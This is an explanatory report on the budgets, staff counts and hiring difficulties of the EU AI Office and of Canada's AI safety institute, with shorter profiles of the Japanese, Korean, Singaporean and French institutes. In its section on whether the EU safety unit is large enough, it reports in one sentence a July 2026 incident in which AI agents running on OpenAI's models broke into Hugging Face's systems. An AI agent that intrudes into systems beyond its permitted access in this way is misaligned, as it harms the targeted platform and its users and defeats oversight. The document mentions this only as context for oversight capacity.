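# Budgets and staff of the EU AI Office and of the AI safety institutes of Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France

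## Which bodies are these, and what do their budget and staff figures count?

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies the risks of AI systems, tests the systems, or develops methods for testing them, usually without power to enforce rules. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Within fifteen months, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France had each set up a comparable body or given the job to an existing one. All six bodies belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum for joint research and testing that began in November 2024. The Network's mission statement (2024) called its members "technical organisations", a description that fits the EU's body less well than the other five.

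### One regulator and five institutes

The EU AI Office is the only body of the six with a law to enforce. The European Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect that February, before the AI Act became law, so that preparations could start. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, rather than a separate agency, and works under that department's annual plan. Its main task is to apply the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models, such as large language models, that can do many different tasks.

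The legal powers belong to the European Commission, while the Office investigates, evaluates models and helps prepare decisions. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists these powers as evaluating models, requesting information and corrective measures from their developers, and applying sanctions. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that information requests, and access to models where necessary, would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's report on the Office's safety staff.

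Unlike the EU AI Office, the five national institutes cannot compel developers to do anything. They advise governments, test systems or pay for research. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the British, American and Japanese institutes, and sets the EU AI Office apart because its mandate is much broader.

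The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened on 12 November 2024 as an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) sets out two streams of research. CIFAR, a research organisation based in Canada, funds projects led by outside researchers, while the National Research Council, a federal research body, carries out projects directed by the government. The office in the department handles policy coordination and foreign partnerships. On its web page, the institute also promises voluntary guidance for developers, users and the public.

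Japan's institute, J-AISI, dates from February 2024. Its secretariat is in IPA, a government IT agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, a council under the Cabinet Office reviews policy, and four public research institutes are partners alongside IPA. In slides from July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as support. It examines evaluation methods, writes guides for companies and the government, and works with its foreign counterparts.

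The Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, south of Seoul, and is hosted by ETRI, the state electronics and telecommunications laboratory. At the opening, its first head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that might hold them back abroad and would not act as a regulator (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024). Under a later general AI law, the science minister is to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute to research and analyse risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, the date given in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) covers the institute in its own article, and fact-finding investigations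 and administrative fines in separate chapters near the end.

On 22 May 2024 IMDA, Singapore's government authority for media and telecommunications, designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the country's AI safety institute. The centre announced this in a one-sentence notice, NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Its main task is research. Later that year, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had really become a body like the British institute or had mostly gained a second title.

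France's institute, INESIA (the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security), was the last to begin work, on 31 January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise lead it jointly. It has four members: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of digital regulation experts. According to LNE (2025), INESIA evaluates the reliability of models, helps to secure advanced ones and supports regulation. But the French government's *Projet annuel de performances*, an annex to the 2026 budget bill, gives the lead in applying the AI Act in France to the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, in tandem with the Directorate General for Enterprise.

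### What a budget figure can count

The simplest figure is an annual budget, the sum that a body may spend in one financial year. The financial year starts in April in Canada, Japan and Singapore and in January in South Korea, France and the EU institutions, so the budgets don't all cover the same months. A larger problem is that an institute inside a ministry, a laboratory or a university may have no budget line of its own. The public figure is then some other number, often from a press release.

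A common substitute for an annual budget is a multi-year envelope, which is a total for several years. Canada's institute has one. Dividing an envelope by the number of years allows a comparison with annual budgets, but gives only an average. If a government promises an institute 60 million over five years, the average is 12 million a year, but a new body that still has to hire people might spend 4 million in its first year and 18 million in its fourth. Envelopes also tend to be part of larger ones. The Government of Canada presented its institute as one component of a much bigger AI package in the 2024 federal budget, and a reader could easily attribute to the institute money meant for computing power or for business.

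Much of an institute's budget can also go to people who work elsewhere. Two ministerial briefings from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Question Period Note* (2024) and *Question Period Note* (2025), describe Canada's institute as a way to draw on existing resources and partnerships, with a contribution agreement that channels research money through CIFAR. An institute that works this way can have a sizeable budget and a very small staff.

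Singapore's figure is harder to interpret because it is a grant to the institute's host, the Digital Trust Centre, for a wider purpose. The overview of funding by Araujo and colleagues, taken mostly from an earlier blog post by the analyst Alex Petropoulos, lists money that the centre received in 2022, two years before anyone called it a safety institute, and marks its current funding as unclear. The centre's original field was digital trust in general, so an unknown share of the grant went to work that has little to do with AI safety. The institute's total funding could still exceed the grant, because the government may have added money after 2024.

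Governments can also pay for a new body with money moved from an existing programme, as the EU initially did with its AI Office. Under Article 8 of the founding decision, the Office's officials were to come from existing DG CONNECT staff. The administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, was to cover the Office's external staff, and the programme's AI allocation was to cover its operations. The European Commission left room for changes in later yearly allocations. Reallocated money buys the same work as new money, but adding it to the total of the programme it came from counts it twice.

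Finally, the money a government announces can differ from the money it spends. French budget documents show part of this difference because they list both commitment authorisations, which cap how much an administration may commit, and payment credits, which cap how much it may pay out during the year. If a ministry signs a three-year contract for €9 million in 2026 and pays in equal annual instalments, the 2026 commitment is €9 million and the 2026 payment is €3 million. A press release will usually give the larger figure.

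Actual spending can be hard to establish, even afterwards. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's court of auditors, reviewed the first phase of the national AI strategy, found that many actors had run it and judged the tracking of the money to be patchy. It gave the final total only in the conditional, as what the state "would have" spent. INESIA did not yet exist during that phase, but it also draws on several public bodies and has support from France 2030, a large state investment plan, so its spending will probably be hard to establish too.

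### What a staff figure can count

Staff numbers look more solid than budgets, since a person is either there or not. In practice they vary about as much.

Some staff figures count planned posts, and others count people in post. A planned post is a job that a body has permission or money to fill, and it may stay empty for a year during recruitment. Launch announcements nearly always give planned posts. Some counts also cover only certain kinds of contract. The Commission, for example, distinguishes its permanent officials from "external statutory staff", whose contracts run for a limited time or on other terms, and it pays the two groups from different sources. A count of officials alone would leave out the external staff.

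Staff figures also differ in how they count working time. As the French government defines it, physical headcount is the number of people on the payroll, regardless of their hours. Full-time equivalents weight each person by working time, so two half-time people count as one. The French version also weights by the part of the year worked. A permanent employee at 80% for the whole year counts as 0.8, while someone at 80% on a three-month contract counts as 0.8 × 3/12, or 0.2. This matters a good deal for a young institute. If it hires twelve full-time people on 1 October, its headcount at the end of December has risen by twelve, but its full-time equivalents for the year have risen by only three on the French measure.

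Even an institute's director may work there part-time. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute list its executive director, Akiko Murakami, as also being the current chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. She counts as one person in a headcount, but her full-time equivalent depends on how she divides her week, which is not in the slides.

Secondees work for an institute but stay on another organisation's payroll. They may do the same work as the institute's own employees, but the lender pays their salaries, so the cost does not appear in the institute's budget. Sometimes the institute reimburses the lender, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Bodies that coordinate other organisations may draw on those organisations' employees without a secondment. For example, an LNE engineer who spends two months on an INESIA evaluation remains an LNE engineer and may not be included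 in any count of INESIA's staff.

Suppose a body has 10 full-time employees, 10 half-time staff on its own payroll, and 10 full-time secondees whom other organisations pay. Depending on these choices, it can truthfully report any of five totals.

| Staff reported | What the count includes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Full-time employees only | 10 |
| 15 | Everyone on the body's own payroll, in full-time equivalents | 10 + 5 |
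| 20 | Everyone on the body's own payroll, by headcount | 10 + 10 |
| 25 | Everyone who works there, in full-time equivalents | 10 + 5 + 10 |
| 30 | Everyone who works there, by headcount | 10 + 10 + 10 |

The total of 20 is ambiguous even with a label such as "full-time and other staff", because the 10 employees and 10 secondees, without the half-timers, also make 20. The largest figure in this example is three times the smallest, even though all the figures are correct.

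The choice of staff count affects any calculation that uses it. If the invented body has an annual budget of 3 million, it spends 300,000 per person on the narrowest count and 100,000 on the widest. The first figure suggests high salaries or expensive computing, and the second suggests a rather frugal office. The 15 full-time equivalents on the body's own payroll are probably a better match for the budget, because they are the people it pays. That count gives 200,000 per person.

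Budget and staff figures also depend on which part of an organisation is counted. The EU AI Office has units for AI safety, regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation policy, health and other socially beneficial uses of AI, so its total staff is too broad a measure of how many people in Brussels can test a frontier model. Counting only the safety unit may be too narrow, however, if lawyers in the compliance unit work on the same cases. The smaller institutes are small groups within a laboratory or university that has a large staff of its own.

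## How many people and how much money does the EU AI Office have?

At the end of July 2026 the EU AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission official. The Office's money comes from several lines of the EU budget, and the Commission does not seem to publish a total.

### The headcount since 2024

At the end of January 2024, a few days after announcing the AI Office, the Commission told diplomats from the member states that the Office would need about 100 people. This plan was the first staffing figure to become public. Euronews saw the minutes of the meeting, and *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) reports that 80 people would come from outside the Commission and 20 would transfer from within it.

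The Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that by May the Commission had raised the number to more than 140 staff when the Office began work on 16 June 2024. This was also a plan, although the wording suggests an office about to open fully staffed. In autumn 2025 the Office had only "more than 125" people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160.

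The Office did not get that far. Commissioner Virkkunen put its staff at more than 140 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Agence Europe reported by June 2026. The most precise count is 145, which a Commission official gave on 30 July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Office therefore took about two years to reach the size that the Commission had announced for its first day.

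The older figure is still in circulation. The European Commission listed "more than 125 staff" on its web page for the Office in May 2026, at about the time Virkkunen gave the higher number. In October 2026, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, again gave "around 125". The reporter probably took this from the web page, since a current count of 125 would mean that the Office had lost 20 people in the ten weeks after enforcement began. There seems to be no official count since July.

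| Date | Staff | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 100 | Planned | Kroet |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned for the opening | Law Society Gazette |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | In post | Transformer |
| May 2026 | More than 125 | In post, probably out of date | European Commission |
| By June 2026 | More than 140 | In post | Agence Europe |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | In post | Soares |
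| October 2026 | Around 125 | In post, probably from the older web page | The New Indian Express |

None of these sources says whether the figure is a headcount or full-time equivalents, or whether it includes secondees.

The safety unit's size also varies between sources, though by less. Virkkunen said in her reply that it had over 40 staff, and that most of the Office's safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, the Commission official said that unit had 38 and the regulation and compliance unit had 34. A few people joining or leaving, or a few posts included in one count but not another, would be enough to explain the differences.

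According to the official's figures, 72 of the EU AI Office's 145 staff work in its safety and compliance units, which do most of the supervising. The other 73 work in the remaining four units, or possibly in the Office's management.

### The 38 extra posts

Just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, news reports announced that the Office was growing. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story, described an additional 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. A reader could easily conclude that the Office had 183 staff that month. It did not, because the 38 were posts that the Commission had yet to fill. (That the safety unit also had 38 people at the time is a coincidence, and a confusing one.)

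The posts go back to November 2025, when *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted to hire another 53 people. Two weeks later, the European Commission explained why in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill that proposed to amend the AI Act and give the Office work that would otherwise fall to national authorities. The Office would supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own language model. It would also supervise AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, and from 2028 it would run a "sandbox", a supervised environment in which companies can test new systems.

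EU bills come with a financial statement, and this one settles the relation between the two numbers. The European Commission estimated that the new work would take 53 full-time equivalents. It planned to cover 15 of them by moving people who already worked for the Office:

- 5 officials
- about 5 contract staff with legal and procedural skills
- 3 contract staff for the sandbox
- 2 people with IT and administrative skills

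That leaves 38 new posts, so the 38 from August 2026 are among the 53 from November 2025. The wording also suggests this, because Soares writes that the Commission proposed the 38 employees to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", a phrase from the financial statement. Adding 53 to the Office's staff would count 15 people twice, and adding another 38 would count most of the expansion twice.

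Recruitment is running later than planned. In the financial statement, the Commission budgeted for six months of the additional external staff in 2026, and the bill became law roughly on that schedule. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), negotiators reached a deal on 7 May and Parliament approved it on 16 June, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* dates the start of the new rules to 27 July. But in July the Commission invited applications for "approximately 40" contract jobs "over the year 2027" (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). These are probably the 38 posts, rounded up, although the match is not exact because the financial statement also allowed for a few national experts on secondment.

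Even the 2027 date is conditional, because the call makes the jobs subject to the EU's 2027 budget and to its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The European Commission also reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. So the Office took on its new duties at least five months before the people meant to carry them out can start work.

The gap is less serious because the same law postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. If recruitment goes to plan, most of the new staff will be in place before the heaviest part of the work begins. But the rules on transparency and prohibited practices already apply, and the Office has to enforce them for the systems in its remit with its current staff.

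### Where the money comes from

The Commission's plan to pay for the Office out of the Digital Europe Programme, rather than with new money, worried some member states. At the meeting in January 2024, Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute the money, Kroet reported. They also wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission answered that it did not expect additional financing within the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. Its answer did not specify which projects would get less money.

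How much it moved is unclear. The figure usually quoted is €46.5 million. Transformer took it from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. Transformer does not cite a Commission document for the figure or give the period it covers. The figure is best read as an outside estimate of the initial funding, not an annual budget.

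Heading 7, the administration section of the EU's long-term budget, pays the salaries of permanent officials in all Commission departments, including those in the Office. The Digital Europe programme pays for the Office's contract staff and seconded national experts, as the founding decision provided. Moving an official to the Office from another part of DG CONNECT therefore adds nothing to the Commission's wage bill, while hiring a new contract engineer uses up Digital Europe money.

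The financial statement of the Digital Omnibus gives a rare view of what these people cost. For 2027 the European Commission set aside the following amounts for the Office's new tasks:

| Item | 2027, € million | Paid from |
|---|---|---|
| 48 external staff | 4.858 | Digital Europe |
| 5 officials | 0.940 | Heading 7 |
| Other administrative costs | 1.450 | Almost all Digital Europe |
| Operations | 0.500 | Digital Europe |
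| Total | 7.748 | |

The total for 2026 was €4.1 million, because the external staff would work for only half the year. These sums include the 15 people the Office already employed. External staff cost an average of about €101,000 a year each. At that rate, the 38 new posts alone come to roughly €3.8 million. An official costs about €188,000.

Those two averages allow a rough estimate of the Office's payroll. If all 145 staff cost as much as the external staff, the total would be about €15 million a year, and if all were officials, about €27 million. The real figure should be between the two, depending on the mix of contracts, which the Commission's counts do not show. On this estimate, €46.5 million would pay the present staff for between one and a half and three years, with nothing left for computing, studies or outside experts.

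According to the financial statement, the expansion is again funded entirely by redeploying existing money. The additional staff costs for 2026 were to come from Digital Europe's administrative funds, and those for 2027 from the part of the programme meant for AI projects. The Commission justified this by saying the changes to the law would help speed up the development and use of AI in Europe. The three Nordic governments' question from 2024 still applies, since each additional supervisor leaves a little less money for the projects that the programme was set up to fund.

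### The €9 million contract for outside help

The Office also buys expertise. In May 2025 it opened a tender for technical help in assessing the systemic risks of general-purpose models, meaning risks of large-scale harm (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)). The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money also came from Digital Europe, and bids were due on 25 August 2025 (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

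The tender had six lots, which different bidders could win. Five of them each covered one kind of risk. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the value of four:

| Lot | Value, € million |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.8 |
| Cyber offence | 2.0 |
| Loss of control over AI systems | 1.8 |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.2 |
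| Sociotechnical risks and the sixth lot together | 2.28 (the remainder) |

The €9.08 million tender is substantial for an office of this size. At €101,000 a person, it would pay about 90 contract staff for a year, more than the safety and compliance units have between them. This slightly overstates how many people the tender could fund, because a contractor's price also has to cover overheads and equipment.

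A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply threat models, benchmarks for particular risk scenarios and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), a consortium member, announced in February that it would develop the biological threat evaluations and that it had done similar work for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The policy groups SaferAI and GovAI are also members. The winners of the other five lots are less clear.

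Hiring contractors avoids some of the Office's hiring problems, since a consortium can set its own pay and use people who could not become EU staff. But the process was slow. Nine months passed between the opening of the tender and SecureBio's announcement, which left six months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Contractors can build tests and report the results, but the Commission still needs its own staff who understand those results well enough to defend a decision against a large company's lawyers.

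### Why hiring has been slow

Pay is the obvious difficulty in hiring AI specialists. The Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. Transformer compared this with the seven-figure pay that technical staff can easily earn at the leading AI companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that most people in Europe would consider the Office's salaries good, but that the salaries are not competitive for AI specialists. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave managers little room to raise an offer for a candidate they badly want.

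The hiring procedure adds to the problem because it takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The institute is also a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses. Under the call for the 2027 posts, applicants must fill in a form and register in a separate database run by EPSO, the EU's recruitment office. When a post becomes free, DG CONNECT searches the database and may invite the best matches to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. Neither the test nor the interview guarantees an offer. Someone who applied before the deadline in September 2026 might start work well over a year later, on a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years in total.

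Staff must be EU citizens, which further limits who the office can hire. The July 2026 call also requires a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Transformer reported pressure to keep a balance between the 27 member states, though Baneth doubted there was a fixed rule and thought it was more of an unspoken political wish. According to Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface, very few AI experts have European nationality, and many of them prefer the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels.

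Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it is also publicly funded. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and has been able to pay more than the usual civil service rates. At least two people moved to it from the EU AI Office in 2025. The two bodies need somewhat different people, however, because the British institute has no law to enforce and its staff can concentrate on advanced models.

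The Office has still attracted some well-qualified staff. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and early members of the safety unit came from Oxford, Google and the British institute. Senior posts have been harder to fill. In autumn 2025 the safety unit had no head, and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The European Commission later appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the verification and control of AI systems, as adviser. It announced the appointment at the end of July 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

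The Commission has mostly answered such criticism by citing staff numbers. In 2025 it pointed to the 35 people it was about to recruit, and in 2026 Virkkunen pointed to the size and technical background of the safety staff. Neither answer addresses pay or procedure, and the call for 2027 keeps the citizenship rule and the standard contract terms. One small sign of effort is that in July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for an administrative assistant whose main tasks may include helping to recruit staff for the Office's new enforcement work.

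### What the staff have produced

For its first two years the Office mostly wrote rules and explained them. The best-known result is the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it through a long consultation, so the Office largely organised the work. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

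By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send more information requests to everyone else. That should let the Office, a small regulator, spend less time on companies that cooperate.

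The press release on the start of enforcement lists the rest of the output so far:

- guidelines on prohibited AI practices
- guidelines for providers of general-purpose models
- a template for the public summary of a model's training data
- a second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories
- draft guidelines on transparency duties and on the classification of high-risk systems

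The European Commission also opened online tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts held its first meeting. The same press release does not mention the 38 extra posts.

Enforcement began in August 2026 with two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received requests. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

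Accounts of these letters differ, which makes the workload harder to judge. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) links the "more than 30 companies", some of them Chinese, to questions about safety and security, but Mondaq places those questions in the other set of letters. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, the larger set was mainly about missing paperwork, which a small team can handle, and the number of companies that have to answer the harder technical questions is not public.

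It is also not entirely clear how binding the letters are. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". When the Office supervises AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Christoph writes that providers of general-purpose models can be fined for failing to respond. Most companies will probably answer, since a refusal would invite closer scrutiny.

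On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab 48 reported. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the law had already forced companies to hand over information, but he would not give details. There is no public sign of a fine or formal finding against a provider of a general-purpose model.

The Commission has said even less about model evaluations. AFP reported that the EU took months to test Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. AFP did not say whether the Office ran the tests. Anthropic had also offered ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports DG CONNECT, access to the model.

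The Office's duties have grown again since then. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and the Office shares its enforcement with national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission sent information requests to Google, Apple and Meta on the same day under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Those requests were therefore not a use of the Office's powers under the AI Act.

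### Is the safety unit large enough?

Few people outside the Commission think the Office has enough staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, who also considers the Office significantly under-resourced. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told AFP in October 2026 that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks.

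Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that they should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Her number matches the size of either the safety unit or the compliance unit, but not both combined. SaferAI belongs to the consortium that won part of the Office's tender, so it knows the work well but also has some interest in the budget.

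The Commission maintains that the system works. Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose", and Virkkunen has said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. There are reasonable arguments for this view. Only a few companies develop models advanced enough to fall under the strictest rules. The safety unit can also call on the compliance unit's lawyers, the 60 experts on the scientific panel, ENISA and the contractors from the tender. The AI Act requires companies to test their models and document the results, so the Office mainly has to check that work.

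But checking also takes people. The two units have 72 staff, or roughly two for each of the 30 or more companies that received letters. They also write guidelines, work with 27 national governments and now supervise AI systems as well as models. Christoph compares the Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. He adds that few independent experts are qualified to assess frontier models, which limits how much outside expertise the Office can buy.

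Perhaps the best evidence in this dispute is the European Commission's own financial statement from November 2025, in which it wrote that the Office's staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". This supports the Commission's claim that it had enough people to supervise models, at least as it saw the task then. But the scope has since widened, and the additional staff have not yet arrived. The statement also predates Mythos and the July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

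The call for applications suggests that most of the 38 posts will go to the safety and compliance units. If all of them do and the Commission fills them, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027. That would be an increase of about half, but still 50 short of Pour Demain's figure and 90 short of Voss's. More staff would help the units read companies' documents and run tests, but would have made less difference to the months of waiting for Mythos, a delay AFP attributed to American export controls.

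## What is Canada's C$50 million paying for?

Canada's federal government has twice promised its AI safety institute C$50 million. The first C$50 million comes from the 2024 budget, and more than half pays for research outside the government. The second comes from the national AI strategy of June 2026, which gives few details. The government does not seem to have published how many people work at the institute, whereas the European Commission has released staff counts for its AI Office but no total budget.

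### The first C$50 million

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced the institute in Montreal in April 2024, shortly before the federal budget of 16 April. The Logic reported that it would get C$50 million to assess the harm that "advanced or nefarious" AI systems might do. When the institute opened that November, the Government of Canada described the sum as an "initial budget" over five years.

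The money was a small part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing book for the AI minister, itemises the package:

| Measure | C$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2,000 | 83.3% |
| AI start-ups and adoption, through regional development agencies | 200 | 8.3% |
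| National Research Council support for smaller businesses | 100 | 4.2% |
| Support for workers affected by AI | 50 | 2.1% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2.1% |
| Total | 2,400 | 100% |

For every dollar it promised the institute, the government set aside 40 for computing power.

C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year. The government does not seem to have published yearly amounts, and the launch announcement and later ministerial briefings give only the total. Spending was probably below that average in the first year, because the institute opened more than seven months into the financial year and the first research projects followed only in June 2025, in the next financial year.

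The National Research Council carries out the institute's government-directed projects, but the council's C$100 million for helping small and medium-sized businesses build and use AI is separate from the institute's money. The council also co-leads a C$95 million secure computing facility, with funding from the C$2 billion for computing rather than the institute's budget.

### Who receives it

The largest share, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, the research organisation that the government chose in 2017 as a partner for its first national AI strategy. CIFAR (2024) announced this federal contribution for the institute's outside research on the day the institute opened.

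The C$27 million very probably comes out of the C$50 million, though no official document seems to state this outright. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), an article on CIFAR's website, mentions the C$50 million and then presents CIFAR's C$27 million programme as a key component of the new institute. The government described the CIFAR grants as one of the two research streams of a body with an initial budget of C$50 million. The items in the 2024 package also add up to exactly C$2.4 billion, and none besides the C$50 million is for AI safety.

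On this reading, CIFAR receives C$27 million, or 54% of the money. That leaves C$23 million, an average of C$4.6 million a year, for the National Research Council and the institute's own office in the innovation department. The split between those two does not seem to be public. It is also unclear how much of its share CIFAR needs to run the programme.

According to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), part of CIFAR's money subsidises staff scientists who examine safety questions at Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. These research and training centres are much older than the safety institute. The rest of the money funds projects that bring together researchers in computer science and the social sciences. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said the programme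 would study immediate problems such as bias and AI-generated disinformation, but could not ignore the possibility that AI threatens human survival.

A research council guides CIFAR's programme. Its members come from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three national AI institutes, and CIFAR advertised three more places for outsiders. The institutes therefore have a say in the priorities of a programme that subsidises their staff. This is common in research funding, because the people who know a field best tend to work in it, but it means the council is not a fully independent check on CIFAR's spending.

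### How many people work at the institute?

No federal source appears to give the number of staff or planned posts at Canada's AI safety institute. The launch announcement and the 2025 ministerial note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada both mention a "dedicated office" but give neither figure.

The budget sets a rough upper limit on staff. If each employee costs C$200,000 a year including overheads (an assumed figure), the C$4.6 million a year that does not go to CIFAR would pay for 23 people, with nothing left for computing or travel. Those 23 would include any National Research Council scientists whose salaries the institute covers, so the office is probably a good deal smaller.

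More people than that may work on the institute's projects, since university researchers and council scientists may be on other payrolls. A staff number, if the government published one, would therefore be a better guide to how many people a minister could call on when a worrying new model comes out than to how much research the institute supports.

### What CIFAR has funded

CIFAR's first call was the Catalyst Grant Program, for research the department calls "high-risk, high-reward". In June 2025 it funded ten projects, on subjects such as fighting misinformation, building models that reflect human values and making AI systems safe in real-world use.

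The second call, for Solution Networks, supports groups of researchers who work together for longer. Two networks began in November 2025. One deals with AI-generated content in the justice system, where a court might receive a fabricated recording as evidence. The other aims to make AI models safer and fairer for linguistic minorities by developing ways to reduce dialect bias, the tendency of language models to serve speakers of some dialects worse than others.

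The department's briefings do not give the size of any of these twelve awards. Two other amounts are public. One is for awards of over C$1 million for "sociotechnical challenges" in AI safety, which CIFAR announced in March 2026, according to a headline beside the article by Brooks. The other is a C$1 million contribution to the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The project funds research on alignment, which means making advanced AI systems behave reliably and as their developers intend.

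Canada contributed C$1 million to the British programme. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025) puts the programme's backing at C$29 million, from a coalition that includes Amazon Web Services and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Researchers can apply for grants of up to C$1.8 million, which is more than Canada's whole contribution. They can also get computing resources beyond what a university would normally have, and private investors offer venture capital to projects with commercial promise.

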